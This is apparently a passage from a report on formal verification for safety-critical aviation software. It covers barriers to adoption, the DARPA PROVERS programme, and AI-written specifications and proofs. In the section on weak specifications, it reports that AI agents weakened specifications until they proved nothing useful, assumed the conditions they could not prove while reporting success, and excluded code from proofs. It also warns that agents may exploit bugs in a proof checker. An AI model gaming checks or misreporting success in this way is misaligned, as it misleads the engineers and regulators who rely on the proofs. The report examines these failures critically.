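The shortage is worse for some of these skills than for others. Airbus's developers learned to prove small functions with 12 days of training. Verifying a kernel like seL4 takes far more skill with provers. The errors in MCAS were in its requirements and its assumptions about how pilots would react, and an expert in provers could have helped with those only by working with people who knew how crews respond to alarms.

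### What practitioners named as barriers

The main aerospace study is *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis et al., 2013), funded by the US Air Force's research laboratory. Davis, of Rockwell Collins, and colleagues interviewed 31 people from nine organisations, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin, NASA and the FAA. Fourteen were experts in formal methods, nine were novices, five were users and three managed users. The interviewers asked an open question about barriers and sorted the 120 answers into categories. A poster on the same interviews, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, gives the counts.

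| Barrier | Answers | Most common answers in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 | People need a general introduction (7), experts (6) or training in the methods (6) |
| Tools | 20 | Hard to use (5); don't work with each other (4) |
| Industrial environment | 16 | Analysis takes too long for the schedule (3) |
| Engineering | 11 | Uncertain requirements (4) |
| Certification | 11 | No credit for formal methods (4); authorities reluctant to change (3) |
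| Misconceptions | 11 | Scepticism (3); too much emphasis on theory (3) |
| Scalability | 10 | No way to scale the approach (7) |
| Evidence of benefits | 8 | Decision makers see no advantage over testing (7) |
| Cost | 6 | Too expensive or too risky (5) |

Cost came last, which is surprising given how often people cite it. But the categories overlap, since a shortage of experts and slow analysis both make a proof expensive. The interviewers also chose people known to be interested in formal methods, so the sample probably leaves out managers who rejected the idea because of cost. Eleven of the 31 interviewees worked for Rockwell Collins.

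Only one interviewee came from the FAA, so the study says little about how regulators see their own needs. Industry was fairly blunt about regulators. Davis lists several barriers specific to US aerospace, including that certification authorities don't know the techniques or their benefits, and that people need training to evaluate the evidence. Some interviewees also wondered whether a certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court.

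A later and larger survey, *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018), found much the same outside aerospace. Its 216 respondents, professionals in Europe and North America who work on critical software, thought formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but found them hard to use. Scalability, skills and education were again among the main obstacles. Both surveys predate AI systems that can write proofs, so they are a less reliable guide to what people will lack now.

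### PROVERS: can ordinary engineers do the work?

DARPA's PROVERS programme tries to solve the staffing problem with better tools. According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, the goal is to make formal methods accessible to ordinary software developers and systems engineers while changing how they work as little as possible. The programme lasts 42 months and has three phases.

Collins Aerospace leads a team called INSPECTA. In *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, Cofer (2024) compares defence contractors with the big technology companies that already use formal methods. The technology companies have highly skilled staff and control their own development processes. Contractors struggle to recruit such people, and the tools are often fragile and don't fit the contractors' existing processes.

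INSPECTA's tools would divide the work roughly as follows if an engineer changed, for example, the component that checks a drone's routes. When the engineer submits the new architecture model, Collins's AGREE tool automatically checks that the components' contracts still fit together, and emails the engineer if they don't. HAMR, from Kansas State University, generates the code that connects the components on seL4. The engineer writes the component itself in Rust, a memory-safe language, and Carnegie Mellon's Verus proves that it meets a contract written in an extended form of Rust. The University of Kansas is trying to use machine learning to repair proofs broken by a change. Proofcraft is reorganising the seL4 proofs so that moving the kernel to a new processor depends less on specialists.

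The team has two aircraft platforms. DornerWorks is building an open platform with drone mission software that anyone can examine. Collins supplies the other, a small drone that the US Army launches from a tube, along with changes in requirements to test how well the tools handle them. A red team attacks the results, and a separate federally funded research centre measures them. This is a better test than HACMS, where Boeing's engineers could get help from the tools' inventors and most of the published accounts came from participants.

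The technical results so far come mainly from specialists. Collins's researchers ran the RapidEdge mission software on seL4. Proofcraft (2026) met one of INSPECTA's stated goals by completing the functional correctness proof for the version of the kernel that limits each program's processor time. DARPA and Collins don't appear to have published the red team's findings or a trial of product engineers working alone. A convincing trial would give a changed requirement to engineers new to the tools, then record their hours, how often they asked the tools' developers for help, and whether an independent reviewer accepted their specification.

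### Drafting specifications with a language model

Collins has also tested whether a language model can draft the contracts. The evidence is the company's own account, *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026). The example is an infant incubator, which an FAA handbook on requirements describes in 37 pages of text, tables and figures.

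OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, couldn't finish any of the tasks when it had only the requirements. It worked for 33 minutes and read about 19 million tokens (fragments of words). It failed partly because its training had included too little of the contract language.

The engineers then gave the agent reusable rules. One rule turns a sentence of the form "if X, the output shall be Y" into a contract that assumes X and guarantees Y. Another covers requirements that need memory. If the heater must stay as it is while the temperature is in the desired range, the contract has to store the previous command, because the temperature alone doesn't determine whether the heater should be on. With these rules, the agent produced more than 40 contracts in 25 minutes, using about a quarter as much input as in the failed run. However, the demonstration videos label the failed run GPT 5.1 and the successful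 one GPT 5.2, so the newer model may explain some of the improvement.

Collins's verifier can confirm that the contracts fit together and that the code meets them, but not that the contracts mean the same thing as the English requirements, so someone who understands incubators still has to read all 40. An incubator is also much simpler than a drone's mission computer. Tahat and colleagues plan to try a DornerWorks example next and to support Rust code on seL4.

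### AI-written proofs about real software

Language models used to be poor at proving software correct. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites GPT-4's best earlier result, in which it proved 27% of 340 theorems from seL4. The paper's new model, small enough to run on a company's own computers, proved 52% of a different set of 660. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two models that failed on a typical seL4 theorem. They recognised the project but misused one of its special proof commands, and still failed after several rounds of error messages.

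A model that proves 52% of theorems can save much less than half of the work. Suppose a person would need one hour for each of the 341 theorems the model proved and five hours for each of the 319 it missed. The model would then save 341 of 1,936 hours, or about 18%.

AI can now do more than it did in these experiments. *PROMISE* (2026), another study of seL4 theorems, used models as old as GPT-3.5, and the model that Zhang and colleagues trained makes only one attempt at each proof. Agents that run the prover, read its errors and try again have done far better.

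The most relevant result for flight software is a proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify its 6,657 lines of C and assembly in 102 days, starting with only an idea. If both researchers worked on it throughout, that is about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for seL4's first proof. The proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of code, while seL4's had about 24. It also exposed 11 bugs in xv6, whose developers had not designed it for verification.

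This goes further than seL4's proofs. It covers eight processor cores running one shared kernel, whereas the seL4 Foundation doesn't expect to finish the proof of its multicore design until 2028. It also covers the start-up code and the assembly that seL4's proofs leave out. But it doesn't show that programs can't leak data to each other, which seL4's confidentiality proof shows within limits. It also doesn't show that any program makes progress. The theorem specifies what the system may output without requiring any output, so a flight control loop that stopped forever would satisfy a theorem of this kind.

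Other projects used AI to prove narrower properties of more software. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised agents that wrote and proved security software in SPARK, the version of Ada that some aircraft makers already use. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) covers encryption code in Rust. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's proofs about the messaging service Signal.

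| Software | What the proofs establish | Amount of proof |
|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel, 6,657 lines | The kernel keeps its internal rules, even after a power failure | 1.6 million lines |
| SPARK security software, 77,700 lines | No run-time errors; correct results for some parts | 49,280 separate conditions |
| Encryption code in Rust | The code meets its specifications | 125,000 lines |
| 123 open-source libraries | No crash, memory error or failed assertion from 239 entry points | 180 million lines |
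| Signal messaging program | Selected security guarantees for one-to-one messages | Over 3 million lines |

The last two results are narrower than their proof sizes suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the library proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. They don't show that a library gives correct answers. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the Signal proofs cover a small test program, not Signal's whole library.

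AI has greatly reduced the cost of at least some proofs. The encryption project estimates a few dollars per line of Rust, against $362 a line for seL4's correctness proof. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since encryption functions mostly run from start to finish without interruption, and the lower figure may leave out the engineers' time. Philipp spent about 16 hours and €150 on three modules. One took him about six hours, while a junior developer had taken about six weeks to write and prove a version of it. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving overall, but calls the comparison illustrative. The proofs for all three modules rule out run-time errors but don't show that the results are correct.

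AdaCore sells GNAT Foundry, which pairs the same two technologies by having AI write code and SPARK prove it, and connects both to the requirements. In *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, a company article from November 2026, AdaCore promises that the product "proves every line". A buyer would need to ask what it proves about each line, because freedom from overflow and full correctness are very different guarantees. AdaCore is also working with the Carnegie Mellon researchers behind Verus. In *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* (Barker, 2026), AdaCore's product chief, Quentin Ochem, says that AI-written code increases the need for proof and that AI helps developers write the specifications.

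### Why it may not matter who wrote the proof

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. In the earlier example of the counter, the checker runs the same three checks whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

An AI-written proof is easier to trust than AI-written code because a proof checker can verify it. Someone reading 200 lines an hour would need 8,000 hours to read the xv6 proof, and would surely miss mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't need to read it because they could run the checker instead.

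How much money this saves depends on what else the project has to do. Suppose a project needs ten person-years: one for specifications, one for models, six and a half for proofs, and one and a half for preparing evidence for the regulator. If AI cuts the proof work by a factor of 20, the total falls to about 3.8 person-years. That is a large saving, but it reduces the total work by a factor of only 2.6, and more than 90% of what remains is specifications, models, and evidence.

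AI agents still need people to direct them. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at the verification company Galois wrote that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed a "project manager". In the xv6 project, the researchers designed the overall plan and were heavily involved in the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. This is less work than writing 1.6 million lines of proof, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts in operating systems, so their result doesn't show that a typical avionics engineer could do the same.

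### When the specification is wrong or too weak

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs have become easier to produce, so the bottleneck is now specifications, models and assumptions. AI can also make this problem worse, because an agent that has to produce a proof can succeed by weakening what it proves.

In both large projects, agents finished proofs by proving less than they were supposed to. Early in the xv6 work, agents changed functions' specifications to make the proofs easier, sometimes until the specifications guaranteed nothing useful. In Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't prove some conditions told the prover to assume them and then reported success. After Philipp banned such assumptions, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places instead.

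An honest mistake can be harder to notice. One of Philipp's agents wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, and swapped two values in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the values. The error became apparent only when the software tried to exchange encrypted data with an existing SSH program. Aviation software may have no independent program to compare with, particularly for a new autonomous function.

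One remedy is to have people review a property of the whole system and use the proofs to test the contracts beneath it. In the fence example, suppose an agent weakens the checker's contract from accepting only waypoints within the rectangle to accepting any waypoint. The checker becomes trivial to prove correct, but the proof that the aircraft stays near the fence fails because it relied on the stronger contract. The xv6 proof has this structure. Its final theorem is about what appears on the screen when someone types a command, so a useless contract for a function that the command depends on would have blocked the final proof.

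The top-level property can still be wrong. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving a crash was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

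Engineers can catch some empty theorems by adding faults to the software and rerunning the proof. If someone changes the rate limiter's limit from 2 to 3 and the proof still succeeds, the contract is too weak. AI makes it practical to repeat this with thousands of faults. Engineers can't use this method to find requirements that are precise but dangerous, as those for MCAS were.

DO-178C's rules on independent checking should help too. An applicant who let one AI system write the code, the contract and the tests would probably struggle to convince an authority that the checks were independent, because the same misreading of a requirement could appear in all three. Philipp gives this risk as a reason to review generated tests.

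### Trusting the checker and the translation

An AI system that only suggests proofs shouldn't need tool qualification, since another tool checks everything it produces. The project still has to qualify that checker. It also has to qualify any tool that translates the software or processor into logic, unless people verify the translation another way.

The xv6 project found two faults of this kind. Its processor model came from RISC-V International, which maintains the processor's specification. The model let one core restore a memory mapping that another core had just removed. The researchers found this because it blocked a proof. A fault that made the software look safer than it is would not have blocked a proof, so nobody would have had the same reason to look for it.

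The other fault was in the tool that translates this model for the Lean prover. In the original, "A and B" runs B only if A is true, but the translation always ran both. For example, if A means "a new altimeter reading has arrived" and B means "take the reading and check that it is above 500 feet", the translation would take a reading even when none had arrived. Any proof would then be about a different program.

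An agent found that fault while moving the finished proof from one prover, Rocq, to another, Lean. Checking a proof in two provers used to be far too expensive for most projects. If agents can translate proofs cheaply, applicants could use two independently written checkers, much as aircraft use dissimilar computers. Both checks would still depend on the same model of the processor, so an error in that model could invalidate both.

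Bugs in a checker also matter more when AI writes the proofs. A person who makes an ordinary mistake is unlikely to hit a rare bug that hides it, but an agent that submits millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes is more likely to find one, even without trying to cheat.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community compiled the code and confirmed that the formal version of the hypothesis means the same as the ordinary one, that the code proves it, and that the proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean's core. A regulator could ask for the same checks on flight software. Confirming that the formal version has the right meaning would be much harder, because engineers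 often disagree about what an aircraft should do, while mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says.

The new xv6, library and Signal proofs apply to compiled code, so they don't rely on a compiler and could address the problem that made CompCert's qualification important. Philipp's proofs apply to source code and depend on an ordinary compiler. Proofs about compiled code, however, need an accurate model of the processor. The xv6 and library proofs use RISC-V, so a flight control computer with a PowerPC processor, like the Little Bird's, would need another model.

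### Maintaining and defending what nobody wrote

An aircraft may stay in service for decades, and its manufacturer has to maintain the software and explain it to regulators and accident investigators. Tahat and colleagues call it "folly" to generate a "pile of code" that the developers don't understand. They propose having AI also produce architecture models and contracts that people can inspect.

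Agents have done well at routine maintenance. Because the xv6 proof covers compiled code, any change to the source can move instructions and addresses throughout the program and break proofs everywhere. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that each time they recompiled the kernel, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. This makes r, the relative cost of repair in the lifetime cost formula, very small. Reorganising the proofs was harder. Agents tended to duplicate existing work or go back to the old design unless someone supervised them closely.

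The proofs may become almost impossible for people to maintain. Human experts write general commands that can still work after small changes. The xv6 agents often replaced these with detailed steps for one case, which the checker could process faster. A manufacturer with such proofs would depend on AI to repair them whenever it changed the software. Later models will probably be better at this, but a defence contractor may not be allowed to send its code to them. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues designed their small model to run locally.

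Their model also writes an explanation of each step, meant to help people inspect and repair the proof. Isabelle checks the proof but not the explanation, so a correct proof could come with a false explanation.

Engineers can defend a proof without explaining every line of it. Most of what DO-333 adds concerns the notation, the soundness of the method, the assumptions, and whether the formal requirements preserve the meaning of the original ones. Engineers who understand the system can prepare this material even if they didn't write the proof. After an accident, investigators would also want to know which assumption had failed, and a complete list of assumptions would help them more than the proof itself.

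DO-178C still requires people to review the code and trace it to the requirements. Philipp found the agents' SPARK code reviewable but untidy, with duplicated logic and comments that didn't match the code. Agents work so fast that review could soon take longer than writing and proving the code combined. Both the manufacturer and the authority would then need more engineers who can judge requirements and evidence. Davis's interviewees thought the authority lacked such engineers in 2013.
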